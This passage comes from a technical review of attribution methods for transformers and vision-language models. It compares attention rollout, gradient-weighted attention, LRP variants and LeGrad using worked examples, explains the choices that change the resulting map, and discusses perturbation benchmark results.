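Rollout gives the same map for every answer and can't separate support from opposition. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept its product of layers but replaced the attention weights with a product of two other quantities. For layer $l$, with $\nabla A$ for the gradient of the target score with respect to the attention weights and $R^A$ for their LRP relevance, they compute

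$$\bar A_l = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\bigl(\nabla A_l \odot R^{A}_l\bigr)^+$$

and multiply these matrices from the last layer to the first. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative values to zero. The map is the row for the token whose final vector the classifier reads. This method is often called Transformer Attribution.

The LRP component of gradient-weighted attention counts only positive contributions in linear layers and rescales the relevance wherever the network multiplies two quantities. Chefer and colleagues found that the LRP variants they tested gave nearly the same map for every class, much as Sixt and colleagues would predict for positive-only rules. Weighting by the gradient makes the map class-specific.

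A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the LRP relevance with the attention weight itself:

$$E_l = \mathrm{mean}_h\bigl(\nabla A_l \odot A_l\bigr)^+ \qquad R \leftarrow R + E_l R$$

The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, so after the last layer it equals $(I + E_L)\cdots(I + E_1)$. For a model with only self-attention, this is the same product of layers as before, but without LRP.

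Some vision-language models, such as LXMERT, instead keep text and image in separate streams that read from each other through cross-attention. Chefer and colleagues keep four relevance matrices for such models, starting the within-stream ones ($R^{TT}$ for text and $R^{II}$ for image) at the identity and the cross-stream ones at zero. When text tokens read from image tokens, the updates are

$$R^{TI} \leftarrow R^{TI} + (\bar R^{TT})^\top E^{TI}\,\bar R^{II} \qquad R^{TT} \leftarrow R^{TT} + E^{TI} R^{IT}$$

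The update on the left accounts for previous mixing within each stream. The one on the right accounts for text information that the image tokens received earlier and now return to the text tokens. The update $R^{TI} \leftarrow R^{TI} + E^{TT} R^{TI}$ accounts for self-attention among text tokens, which also mixes the image information they already contain.

The bars mark a normalization that subtracts the identity, rescales each row of the remainder to sum to 1, and adds the identity back. Chefer and colleagues do this because multiplying by gradients usually makes the entries small, so the identity would otherwise dominate. They don't normalize in the self-attention rule, although the same imbalance exists there.

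On DETR, an object detector, these cross-attention rules raised average precision for segmentation to 13.1, from 7.2 with an adapted Transformer Attribution. That advantage doesn't carry over to a decoder that holds visual tokens and words in one sequence, because such a decoder has no cross-attention.

On ViT-Base, an image classifier with only self-attention, the two papers report the following areas under the accuracy curve as pixels are removed, using the predicted class:

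| Method | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive contributions only | 43.49 | 41.94 |
| Attention rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| Attention times gradient | 54.61 | 17.32 |

Chefer and colleagues conclude from such results that LRP is unnecessary. The table supports only the narrower claim that LRP adds little to a method that already uses attention, gradients and rollout. It doesn't include CP-LRP or AttnLRP, which came later. Arras and colleagues note that the AttnLRP paper tested its method against both of these and reported better results.

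### Names for the methods

Attention times gradient has no settled name. Ali and colleagues call it Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), and the software library InterpretDL calls it Generic Attention. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) calls it CheferCAM. TransMM is probably the same computation, since the code repository for the 2021 paper is named Transformer-MM-Explainability. Transformer Attribution is a different computation, but the label "Chefer" alone in a table could refer to either.

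The name "Grad × Rollout" is ambiguous. It could mean multiplying attention by gradients before applying rollout, or multiplying a finished rollout map by a gradient. It could also refer to GMAR (gradient-driven multi-head attention rollout), which is a separate method. A reader needs the formula or the code to know which one a paper used.

Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks, can be adapted to attention in several ways. The version that Bousselham and colleagues call AttentionCAM averages the gradient over each head to give that head one weight, and it uses only the last layer. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), the vision-language model in *Align before Fuse* uses cross-attention maps from the third layer of its multimodal encoder. Neither approach multiplies layers together.

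### The score of a single link

Take one head, with attention weight $\alpha_{ji}$ from receiving token $j$ to source token $i$, value vector $v_i$ and output $o_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of the target score $z$ with respect to the output. Because the output is linear in the weights,

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha_{ji}} = v_i \cdot g_j \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \alpha_{ji}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha_{ji}} = \alpha_{ji}\,(v_i \cdot g_j)$$

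*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) states the equation on the left, for the gradient of a training loss. The rest is short algebra that doesn't come from a published proof. CP-LRP divides the relevance of each output channel $p$ among the source tokens in proportion to their contributions. If that relevance is the channel's value times its gradient, $o_{jp}\,g_{jp}$, token $i$ receives

$$\sum_p \frac{\alpha_{ji} v_{ip}}{o_{jp}}\;o_{jp}\,g_{jp} = \alpha_{ji}\,(v_i \cdot g_j)$$

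This is the same number. Summing it over the source tokens gives $o_j \cdot g_j$, which is gradient-times-input at the head's output. AttnLRP would assign the value vector only half of this amount.

Before negatives are removed or layers are combined, attention times gradient is a value-only attribution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes another value-only method, which also holds the attention matrix constant, and compares it to CP-LRP. None of these methods credits a query within the head for directing attention.

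Gradient-times-input at the source tokens can still differ, because it also counts how each token affects the attention weights. In the derivation by Ali and colleagues, a source token's share of this effect depends on how far its content is from the head's weighted average. If its content equals that average, its share is zero, and all three methods give it the same score within the head.

The two-token head from the earlier sections illustrates the differences. Its tokens have values 2 and −4, their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the target score is three times the output. The gradients of the score with respect to the attention weights are therefore $3 \cdot 2 = 6$ and $3 \cdot (-4) = -12$.

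| | Token carrying 2 | Token carrying −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attention times gradient, signed | 4.50 | −3.00 |
| CP-LRP | 4.50 | −3.00 |
| Attention times gradient, negatives removed | 4.50 | 0 |
| AttentionCAM | −2.25 | −0.75 |
| Transformer Attribution | 9 | 12 |

Raw attention suggests that the second token helped a little, but its content lowered the score by 3 points. AttentionCAM is wrong because the average gradient over the head is −3, which gives the whole head a negative weight.

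The last row is more surprising because Transformer Attribution ranks first the token that lowers the score. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the answer, and its rules give the two attention weights relevances of 1.5 and −1. Multiplying these by the gradients of 6 and −12 gives 9 and 12, both positive. More generally, if the relevance at the head's output equals gradient-times-input, the product is proportional to $\alpha_{ji}(v_i \cdot g_j)^2$ and is never negative, so removing negatives has no effect.

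Real networks have many channels, and the method's LRP rules differ from gradient-times-input in the layers above, so relevance and gradient can differ in sign. In an ablation by Chefer and colleagues, replacing the gradient with the attention weight slightly worsened both perturbation scores, from 54.16 to 52.88 and from 17.03 to 18.23. The sign problem evidently doesn't ruin the method on image classifiers, but a positive value doesn't reliably indicate support for the answer.

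The sign also depends on whether the gradient is taken of the answer's logit or of a loss. A positive gradient means that more attention would help the answer in the first case and hurt it in the second. Applying the same formula to a loss without flipping the sign would therefore keep the links that hurt the answer instead of those that help it.

### Removing negatives and averaging heads

Softmax attention weights are never negative, so removing negative gradient-attention products is the same as removing negative gradients, as *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* does. The order of operations matters much more. Gradient-weighted attention removes negative products in each head before averaging across heads, so a negative product in one head can't cancel a positive one in another.

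Suppose two heads read three patches of the tennis photograph. These link scores are invented:

| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum, as in CP-LRP | Negatives removed, then averaged | Averaged, then negatives removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Umbrella | 4 | −5 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bag | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The umbrella lowers the logit of "Yes" overall, but it gets the highest score because the method keeps only its positive effect through the first head. The bag also lowers the logit, but it gets the same score as a patch that the model ignored. Averaging over heads before removing negatives would stop the umbrella from ranking first, although both patches would then look irrelevant.

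Plain averaging divides the sum over heads by the number of heads. This can't change the ranking within one layer, but it shrinks the attention scores relative to the identity matrix. It also treats all heads as equally relevant. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the relevance of individual heads and found that they differ in importance. Chefer and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for weighting heads by gradients.

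### Combining the layers

Rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers because each attention weight describes only one step. But the gradient at a link in layer 1 already includes everything the later layers do with what the link carries, so multiplying it by those layers' link scores counts their effect again.

In a simple example, a model has two layers with one head each. Attention in layer 1 moves content from patch a to the last position, and the residual connection carries it to the output, where it adds 0.3 to the logit. Attention also moves content from patch b to a word in layer 1, then from that word to the last position in layer 2, which adds 0.5 to the logit. The word's own content has no effect. The example assumes that all these steps are linear with fixed attention weights.

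Both links on patch b's path have a score of 0.5, since each carries the content that adds 0.5 to the logit. Their product is 0.25. The word also gets a score, because the identity matrix in layer 1 assumes that the vector at its position still represents the word:

| | CP-LRP | Gradient-weighted attention | The same, with the target score doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
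| Patch b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Word | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

CP-LRP recovers the actual contributions. Gradient-weighted attention ranks the patches in reverse order and gives the highest score to the word, although the word held only content from a patch. This could matter in a vision-language model if visual information passes through the question's words before it reaches the last position.

The last column shows that the ranking in gradient-weighted attention also depends on the scale of the target score. Doubling that score should double every attribution, as it does in CP-LRP and gradient-times-input. Here it doubles patch a's attribution but quadruples patch b's, which reverses their order. Rollout itself avoids this problem because its entries are proportions.

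Removing negative scores before multiplying layers keeps a patch that lowers the logit from appearing to raise it. If patch b had lowered the logit by 0.5, both links on its path would have scored −0.5, and their product would have been +0.25. The same error would occur on any path with an even number of negative links.

Gradient-weighted attention has no separate step for feed-forward blocks. This omission has a limited effect because these blocks don't move content between token positions. The gradient also passes through them, so an attention link scores near zero if a later feed-forward block removes the content that link carried. But when a position holds content from several patches, the method doesn't track how a feed-forward block changes each patch's share, whereas LRP passes relevance through the block channel by channel.

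### The gradient from the layers above

The equality with CP-LRP requires both methods to use the same gradient at the head's output. CP-LRP computes that gradient while holding attention weights and normalization factors constant in all the layers above, whereas gradient-weighted attention uses the ordinary gradient.

The earlier example of a final normalization shows how large the effect can be. The vector is (3, 4), and the logit is five times the first entry divided by the vector's length, which gives 3. Suppose a head in the last layer added (1, 2) from token A and (0, −1) from token B. With the length held constant, the link scores are 1 for A and 0 for B. With the ordinary gradient, they are −0.32 and 0.48, and removing negatives leaves 0 and 0.48, so B gets all the credit instead of A.

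In this case the ordinary gradient reflects the effect of removing a contribution better than CP-LRP does. Removing A's contribution raises the logit from 3 to 3.54, because the vector gets shorter, and removing B's lowers it to 2.57. CP-LRP divides up the logit with the vector's length fixed at its current value, so it doesn't account for the change in length. The difference between the two maps therefore doesn't prove that gradient-weighted attention is wrong.

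### The case for gradient-weighted attention

The main arguments for the method are practical. It uses the attention matrices and their gradients from one backward pass, and it doesn't need rules for other types of layer. Bousselham and colleagues measured its speed at 21 images per second on ViT-B/16, compared with 4.0 for LRP. That gap probably reflects older LRP software, since CP-LRP and AttnLRP can also run as a single modified backward pass.

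Attention times gradient also avoids the huge relevances that the basic LRP rule produces when two large terms nearly cancel, because it never divides by their sum. Chefer and colleagues describe this problem for residual connections, and their first method needs a normalization to control it. Attention times gradient gives each link one number for all channels, which averages out some noise before the map reaches the patches.

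Unlike rollout, the method can produce different maps for "Yes" and "No". Using the correct class instead of the predicted one improved its scores on ViT-Base modestly, from 54.61 to 55.67 on one measure and from 17.32 to 16.72 on another, where lower is better. Sixt and colleagues' warning that long products of non-negative matrices converge still applies to some extent. Each matrix here depends on the answer, which should slow or prevent the convergence, but differences that arise only in the upper layers can still be lost in the product.

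### LeGrad

Bousselham and colleagues go further with LeGrad and drop both the attention weight and the product of layers. For each layer, they average the token vectors and apply the final classifier directly to the result, which gives a score $s^l$ for the chosen class or text prompt. The attribution of token $i$ in that layer is

$$E^l_i = \frac{1}{HN}\sum_h \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial \alpha^{(h,l)}_{ji}}\right)^{\!+}$$

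with $H$ heads and $N$ tokens. They then average over layers and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. Because nothing multiplies one layer by another, LeGrad avoids the double counting, and doubling the score leaves the ranking unchanged.

Without the attention weight, though, LeGrad's score measures how much a patch would help if the model attended to it more, rather than how much the model used it. A patch with a weight of 0.01 and a gradient of 10 contributes 0.1 to the output, and a patch with a weight of 0.9 and a gradient of 1 contributes 0.9, but LeGrad scores the first patch ten times higher.

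Bousselham and colleagues defend this by pointing to background tokens that receive a lot of attention but don't affect the answer. They report that these tokens have gradients near zero, so LeGrad filters them out, whereas they appear as artifacts in CheferCAM's maps. Multiplying the attention weight by a gradient near zero should also suppress them, so the artifacts may come more from how CheferCAM combines layers.

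Their ablations support removing negative gradients. On ViT-L/14, keeping them lowered the score from 54.48 to 52.01 when the least relevant regions were removed first, where higher is better, and raised it from 15.23 to 16.80 when the most relevant were removed first, where lower is better. Intermediate settings fell in between. Negative gradients seem to add more noise than information in this method, at least on image models.

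The formula in *LeGrad* doesn't support its supplement's claim that the method shares LRP's principles and that averaging over layers implicitly ensures conservation. In the two-token head, the gradients with negatives removed are 6 and 0, which don't sum to the target score of 1.5. Rescaling every map to the same range also discards the total.

The paper's direct comparison with LRP is a localization test that measures overlap with object outlines for an OpenCLIP model. LeGrad scored 58.7%, CheferCAM 47.5% and LRP 33.6%. The test did not include CP-LRP or AttnLRP. Bousselham and colleagues also describe LeGrad as on par with LRP on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of synthetic bird images, but they list the method there as "Chefer LRP", which is presumably Transformer Attribution.

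## How is each method applied to one answer token, and which choices change the map?

All three methods can explain the same run of a model, so they share most of the procedure. Suppose the model has answered "Yes" to "Is there a tennis racket?"

1. Freeze the generated text. *Tracing the Evidence*, for instance, records one reply per question and gives it to every attribution method.
2. Feed the image, the question and any generated text before "Yes" through the model in a single pass. A decoder predicts each token at the position before it, so the last position of this sequence produces the logit of "Yes".
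3. Choose the target score, such as that logit.
4. Run backwards. Gradient-times-input uses the ordinary gradient, and LRP can use the altered gradient of CP-LRP or AttnLRP. Gradient-weighted attention takes the gradient with respect to the attention weights, combines the layers and reads the row for the last position.
5. Keep the scores at the image positions and draw them on the photograph.

Two mistakes can leave the map blank. Models usually cache the keys and values of earlier tokens during generation, and a backward pass that treats this cache as a constant never reaches the image. In gradient-weighted attention, reading the row for "Yes" also gives zeros, because that row comes after the prediction.

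With LRP, it is also worth checking that the altered model still gives the same output. *HiLRP* (2026), which applies CP-LRP to several image models, reports a difference below one millionth.

### Logit, log-probability or difference

The logit of "Yes" can include evidence that has little to do with choosing "Yes" over "No". A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a patch that raises every logit equally has no effect on the answer. These contributions are invented:

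| Patch | To the "Yes" logit | To the "No" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Net | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Umbrella | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The net ranks first when the target is the logit, although it contributes little to the difference between "Yes" and "No". If that difference is the target, the racket ranks first and the umbrella counts against the answer. The difference is the better target for explaining why the model chose "Yes" over "No". Arras and colleagues used this kind of target in their verb test.

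The log-probability compares the answer with every other token, weighted by probability. If "Yes" has probability $p$ and "No" has all the rest, then

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,(\nabla z_{\text{Yes}} - \nabla z_{\text{No}})$$

For gradient-times-input and LRP, the map is then the difference map multiplied by $1-p$. The ranking is the same, but at $p = 0.99$ every score is 1% as large. In gradient-weighted attention, this shrinkage can change the ranking, because the method multiplies scores across layers. Conservation also fails, because the scores don't sum to the log-probability. At $p = 0.9$, the logit difference is 2.20, so scores that sum to it shrink to a total of 0.22, while the log-probability is −0.11.

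*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the log-probability as the starting relevance for AttnLRP. Taken literally, its formula multiplies the logit's map by $\log p / z$, where $z$ is the logit. A log-probability is never positive, so this would reverse every sign in the map whenever the logit is positive.

The counting study, *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, has a similar problem. It takes the gradient of a cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability, and keeps the positive part. As printed, the formula therefore keeps the attention links that make the answer less likely. The code may include a minus sign that the formula leaves out.

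### Where the backward pass stops

The backward pass can stop at the visual tokens as they enter the language model, or continue to the patch embeddings (the encoder's first vectors, one per patch) or to the pixels. The choice matters because the encoder's attention layers mix information between patches, so the visual token at a patch of sky may carry information about the racket.

Suppose the visual tokens at the racket and the sky receive 4 and 3 points. Half of the racket token's relevance traces back to the player's arm, and all of the sky token's relevance traces back to the racket:

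| Stopping point | Racket | Arm | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Patch embeddings | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Both rows add up to 7, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. The first row shows where the language model picked up the evidence. The second shows where in the photograph that evidence came from, so it is the row to use for finding which part of the picture mattered.

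Gradient-times-input and LRP can both score individual pixels. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) combines the gradient with the pixel values for each token of a model's reasoning, then marks the top 1% of pixels. *HiLRP* traces relevance back to the pixels in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. *HiLRP* holds the caption fixed, so all the relevance goes to the image. In a vision-language decoder, the question's words also receive relevance, so the image scores alone don't add up to the logit.

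When gradient-times-input is applied to pixels, the scores depend on which colour has the value zero. Image preprocessing usually subtracts an average colour, so a pixel of exactly that colour has the value zero and scores zero, however strongly the answer depends on it.

Gradient-weighted attention usually stops at the visual tokens because it uses the language model's attention matrices. The encoder has attention matrices too, but the layer that converts its output into visual tokens typically has none. Continuing past that layer would require assuming that each visual token represents only its own patches.

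In some models, image features enter at more than one point. *Through the LENS* describes how Qwen3-VL also injects them into several early decoder layers. Gradient-times-input or LRP computed only at the language model's input therefore misses part of the image's contribution, and the scores from all the injection points have to be added together.

### Noise in the vision encoder

Tracing the attribution back to the pixels adds noise. *GLIMPSE* describes how raw gradients fluctuate strongly across layers, a problem called gradient shattering, and produce speckled maps. Ky and colleagues also say that noise from the vision encoder often makes attention-based maps diffuse.

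Much of the noise comes from cancellation. A derivative sums positive and negative contributions from many paths through the network. When these nearly cancel, a small change in the input can flip the sign of the sum, so neighbouring pixels can get opposite scores.

The epsilon-rule has the same weakness. In the earlier example with contributions of 10 and −9, it turned one point of relevance into 19 points in absolute terms. If this happened in three successive layers with no cancellation in between, one point would become 6,859. The gamma-rule would give about 232 at $\gamma = 0.25$ and 18 at $\gamma = 1$. The relevance still sums to one point in every case, but the gamma-rule adds much less noise.

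Because of this noise, AttnLRP uses the gamma-rule in vision transformers but keeps the epsilon-rule in language models. A natural setup for a vision-language model is therefore the gamma-rule in the encoder and the epsilon-rule in the decoder.

Achtibat and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ on image classifiers, though, so an encoder inside a vision-language model may need a different value. The gamma-rule could also reduce the difference between the maps for "Yes" and "No", as Sixt and colleagues found for rules that favour positive contributions. Comparing the two maps at the visual tokens and again at the pixels would show whether the encoder's rules have made them more alike.

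### Combining channels and treating signs

Gradient-times-input and LRP give every channel of a visual token its own score. The usual ways of combining these scores can rank two tokens in opposite orders:

| Channel scores | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −4 | 1 | 9 | 6.4 |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |

Only the signed sum preserves conservation. The other two measure how much activity passes through a token, including activity that cancels out. Gradient-weighted attention has one number per link, so it doesn't require this choice, but it does require combining heads.

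*Real Images, Worse Judgments* takes the absolute value of each token's score after summing the channels, then divides it by the total over all tokens to compare how much attribution goes to the image and how much to the text. This is reasonable for measuring overall influence, but it hides whether a patch supports "Yes" or counts against it. *Tracing the Evidence* also ranks tokens by absolute score in its perturbation tests, which can put strong evidence against the answer at the top of an AttnLRP ranking.

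### From tokens back to the photograph

Each visual token covers an area of the image whose size depends on the model. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 visual tokens and LLaVA-NeXT uses 2,880, according to *LearnPruner* (2026). This fivefold increase fits LLaVA-NeXT's practice of cutting a large image into tiles and adding a reduced copy of the whole image. The racket then appears twice, once in a tile and once in the reduced copy.

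Suppose an overview token with a score of 2 covers the same area as four tile tokens with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, each filling one cell of the map. Dividing the overview score equally among the four cells and adding the tile scores gives 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which preserves the total of 3. Copying the full overview score into each cell gives 3, 2, 2 and 2, for a total of 9. A nearby cell with 1.8 from its tile and nothing from the overview would rank first among the five after dividing, but last after copying.

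If one visual token stands for four merged patches, a map computed at the visual tokens has only one score for all four, while LRP can continue into the encoder and score each patch separately. A fair comparison requires summing these finer scores within each merged area first. Smooth interpolation makes a coarse map look more precise than it is and can move its highest point.

### Longer answers and reasoning text

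When an answer has several tokens, such as "tennis racket", each token has its own map. The map for "racket" may highlight little of the image, because the word "tennis" already makes "racket" likely. An explanation of the whole answer has to combine the maps.

Gradient-times-input and LRP are both linear in the starting score, so one backward pass from the sum of the tokens' logits gives the sum of their maps. *Tracing the Evidence* describes AttnLRP as needing one pass per target token, but this is only necessary to get a separate map for each token.

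The counting study collects the gradients for all the selected tokens in one pass, while *GLIMPSE* runs one pass per generated token. The two procedures can give different maps even when every other setting is the same, because gradient-weighted attention removes negative values and multiplies layers, which makes it nonlinear.

Reasoning text causes a larger problem. Suppose the model writes "The player is holding a racket" before it answers "Yes". The answer may depend mostly on the written word "racket". Relevance that reaches this word's input vector stops there, because the written text is treated as fixed input and the model's choice of the word isn't traced. The image patches can look almost irrelevant, even though they led the model to write "racket".

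*Tracing the Evidence* addresses this with a method called VTRACE. It first scores how much every token draws on every earlier one, then adds up the direct and indirect paths. Write $W$ for the matrix of these scores, scaled so that the largest is 1:

$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = (I-W)^{-1} - I$$

The sum has finitely many terms because each token can draw only on earlier ones. If the answer draws 0.1 directly from the racket patch and 0.8 from the written word, and the word draws 0.5 from the patch, the patch's total is $0.1 + 0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5$.

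In one of the paper's examples, a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st along the strongest path and 2nd when all paths were included. We can't tell from one chosen example how often this happens. VTRACE computes $W$ from attention and value vectors, so it isn't a version of any of the three methods, although those methods could use the same two-step approach.

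Asking the model for a one-word answer avoids the problem, but the map then explains an answer given without reasoning, for which the model may use different evidence.

### Gradient-weighted attention for generated answers

*GLIMPSE* multiplies attention weights by their gradients and removes the negative values, as Chefer and colleagues do. It then gives more weight to heads whose attention falls on links with large positive gradients, and rescales each row of the resulting matrix $E_l$ to sum to 1.

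Each layer also gets a weight $c_l$. With $n_l$ for the total size of the gradients in layer $l$, the weight and the update are

$$c_l = \frac{n_l\,e^{0.2\,l}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{0.2\,k}} \qquad R \leftarrow R + (I + c_l E_l)\,R$$

On its own, the exponential would give the last 12 layers of a deep model about 91% of the weight. The paper justifies this emphasis on late layers by the noise that builds up in early ones, but its ablations measure only agreement with human attention, so they don't show that the late layers are more faithful.

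As printed, the update counts $R$ twice, which halves the effect of attention relative to the identity matrix. With this halving and layer weights that add up to 1, more than three quarters of the relevance that the last position assigns through attention comes from single attention steps. GLIMPSE is therefore closer to a weighted average of single-layer maps than to rollout. This reduces the double counting described in the previous section, but it assigns little relevance to a patch whose information first passed through a word in the question. The rescaling also means that doubling the target score no longer changes the ranking.

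For longer replies, GLIMPSE averages the tokens' image maps, weighting each by the model's confidence in that token and the token's connection to the prompt. This step has no effect on a one-token answer. In one example, the model wrongly mentions noodles, but with low confidence, so the word has little influence on the final map. The separate map for "noodles" is more useful for investigating that mistake.

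The counting study uses a simpler version. It averages the heads equally, adds the identity matrix, rescales each row to sum to 1 and multiplies the resulting matrices from only the last $K$ layers. Because it adds the identity before rescaling, the size of the gradients still affects the map.

Using only the last $K$ layers reduces noise from the early ones, but it assumes that the vector at each position still represents the original token when those layers begin. If the vector for the word "racket" already contains the visual evidence by then, the map assigns relevance to the word instead of the image patch. Choosing $K$ therefore sets another point, inside the language model, where the attribution stops.

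### Software and memory

Modern models often use fused attention code, which computes a head's output without storing the full attention matrix. Gradient-weighted attention needs that matrix, so researchers usually switch to slower code that keeps it. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) notes that the memory for these matrices grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. For raw attention, it avoids storing the full matrices by recomputing only the rows it needs.

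A decoder with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 9.2 billion attention weights for a sequence of 3,000 tokens. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 18 GB, and their gradients take up another 18 GB. Doubling the sequence length quadruples both.

Gradient-times-input and LRP don't need to store these matrices. Within attention, CP-LRP and AttnLRP only block or rescale the gradients to the queries, keys and values, and software can do this outside the fused code.

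AttnLRP can still need a lot of memory. On a 96 GB graphics card, *Tracing the Evidence* measured 87 GB for AttnLRP and 31 GB for VTRACE at around 3,000 tokens. Some of AttnLRP's memory use may come from the particular software, but any backward pass has to store or recompute intermediate values from the forward pass.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists settings that let two other gradient-based methods run on LLaVA-1.5 on a GPU with less memory. They include freezing the model's parameters, turning off the cache and using gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them all. These settings shouldn't change the scores beyond rounding. The paper also caps the longer side of the image at 336 pixels, which can change the map because the model receives a different input.

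### What a report must state

Papers often leave out details that others need to reproduce a map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, an audit of Grad-CAM methods, describes a method that uses a chosen cross-attention layer but doesn't specify which layer. The name a paper gives a method can also be wrong. *GLIMPSE* says that AttnLRP detaches the softmax and uses only the value path, but CP-LRP is the method that does this.

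Before anyone can compare two maps, a report must state:

- the model, the image size, the prompt and the generated text before the answer token
- the target score and its sign, including the alternative answer if the target is a difference
- the stopping point, and how the scores include any image features injected later
- the LRP variant with its rules and constants, or the formula, layers and head weights for gradient-weighted attention
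- how it combines channels and treats negative scores
- how it combines several answer tokens and handles reasoning text
- how it draws merged patches and overlapping tiles on the image, and whether it rescales image and text scores separately

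## Which method's ranking holds up when parts of the image are removed?

The best method depends on the model, the questions and whether the test removes words as well as image patches. Ky and colleagues ran all three families on the same vision-language models, so their benchmark gives the most direct comparison. AttnLRP narrowly came first on a score that combines image and text. When they removed only image patches, attention rollout did best in most cases, although it produces the same map for "Yes" as for "No".

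### The benchmark

Ky and colleagues compared eight attribution methods and a random order on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and an InternVL model with about 2 billion parameters. They used every question in three datasets. RePOPE has yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. CVBench and MMStar are multiple-choice and include harder questions, such as how many scarves are in a photograph or whether a suitcase is on or beneath a book.

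The benchmark lists gradient-times-input as Input×Gradients and gradient-weighted attention as Grad × Rollout. The paper credits Grad × Rollout to Chefer and colleagues' 2021 work but doesn't give a formula, so the exact computation is uncertain. AttnLRP is the only LRP variant tested, so the results don't show how CP-LRP would have done.

Ky and colleagues heavily blurred the removed patches and replaced removed words with a padding token, which models normally use only to fill empty positions. They did not change the instructions around the question. They measured the model's confidence at eleven steps, from 0% to 100% of the patches or words removed.

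### Removing only image patches

The next table gives insertion minus deletion for two of the three models. Higher is better, and a random order should score about zero.

| Method | LLaVA, RePOPE | LLaVA, CVBench | LLaVA, MMStar | InternVL, RePOPE | InternVL, CVBench | InternVL, MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | .013 | .069 | .052 | .021 | .171 | .127 |
| AttnLRP | .013 | .022 | .020 | .033 | .133 | .068 |
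| Grad × Rollout | .110 | .032 | .106 | .018 | .161 | .159 |
| Attention rollout | .141 | .065 | .150 | .211 | .158 | .212 |
| Random order | .003 | .002 | .003 | −.004 | .003 | −.005 |

Rollout ranks first in four of the six columns and gradient-times-input in the other two, both on CVBench. AttnLRP beats gradient-times-input only on InternVL with RePOPE. Adding a gradient to rollout, which should make the map specific to the answer, lowers the score in five columns.

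Rollout does surprisingly well for a method that ignores the answer, possibly because its maps are smooth. Restoring a connected region of a blurred photograph may bring back a whole object, while restoring the same number of scattered patches brings back fragments of many things. The model may also need the same region for most plausible answers. If a photograph has one prominent object and the question is about that object, a map can highlight the right region without being specific to "Yes".

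On Qwen2.5-VL, the test can't separate the methods. Every score on every dataset, including those for the random order, lies between −.005 and .008.

### Language priors

A language prior is a model's tendency to give the answer that usually goes with a question's wording, whatever the image shows. A model that has learned to answer "Yes" to most questions about tennis rackets may still do so when the whole photograph is blurred.

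The maximum score depends on how much the model's confidence changes when the image is blurred. Suppose a model has 0.90 confidence in "Yes" with the original photograph and 0.85 with a fully blurred one. If its confidence stays between these values, the insertion and deletion areas do too, so their difference can't exceed 0.05, even for a perfect map. A score of 0.141 could be nearly the maximum on one model and mediocre on another, so results from this kind of test should also include the model's confidence on the fully blurred image.

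Questions about absent objects cause a related problem. If the model correctly answers "No" to "Is there a tennis racket?", there is no racket to blur. The evidence for "No" is the absence of a racket from the whole image, and removing parts of the image is unlikely to change the answer to "Yes".

Language priors could explain the Qwen2.5-VL results, but so could an implementation error that matched the scores to the wrong patches. Every map would then be effectively random, and every method would score near zero. It is odd that no method beats random on MMStar, because its questions were chosen to require the image. I would rule out such an error before attributing the results to language priors.

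### Why the image and text rankings disagree

Ky and colleagues ran the same test on the words of the question, leaving the image intact, and compared the two rankings of the methods using Kendall's τ. With $C$ pairs of methods in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Overall, τ was −0.06. The two tests agreed on the order of 17 of the 36 pairs of methods and disagreed on 19, about what unrelated rankings would produce. Agreement was higher on RePOPE (τ = 0.22) and MMStar (τ = 0.50), but with only nine methods, even 0.50 can't be clearly distinguished from chance.

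Ky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy between image and text. If the model can reach the same answer from either input alone, removing parts of just one has little effect on that answer, and the resulting ranking is mostly noise.

A simpler explanation for part of the disagreement may be that a method can rank words well but patches badly. On LLaVA-1.5, AttnLRP scored between .32 and .37 on the text of the three datasets, but only between .013 and .022 on the images. Its relevance passes through only the language model to reach the words, but must also pass through the vision encoder to reach the patches. A noisy encoder would produce this pattern even if both tests worked perfectly.

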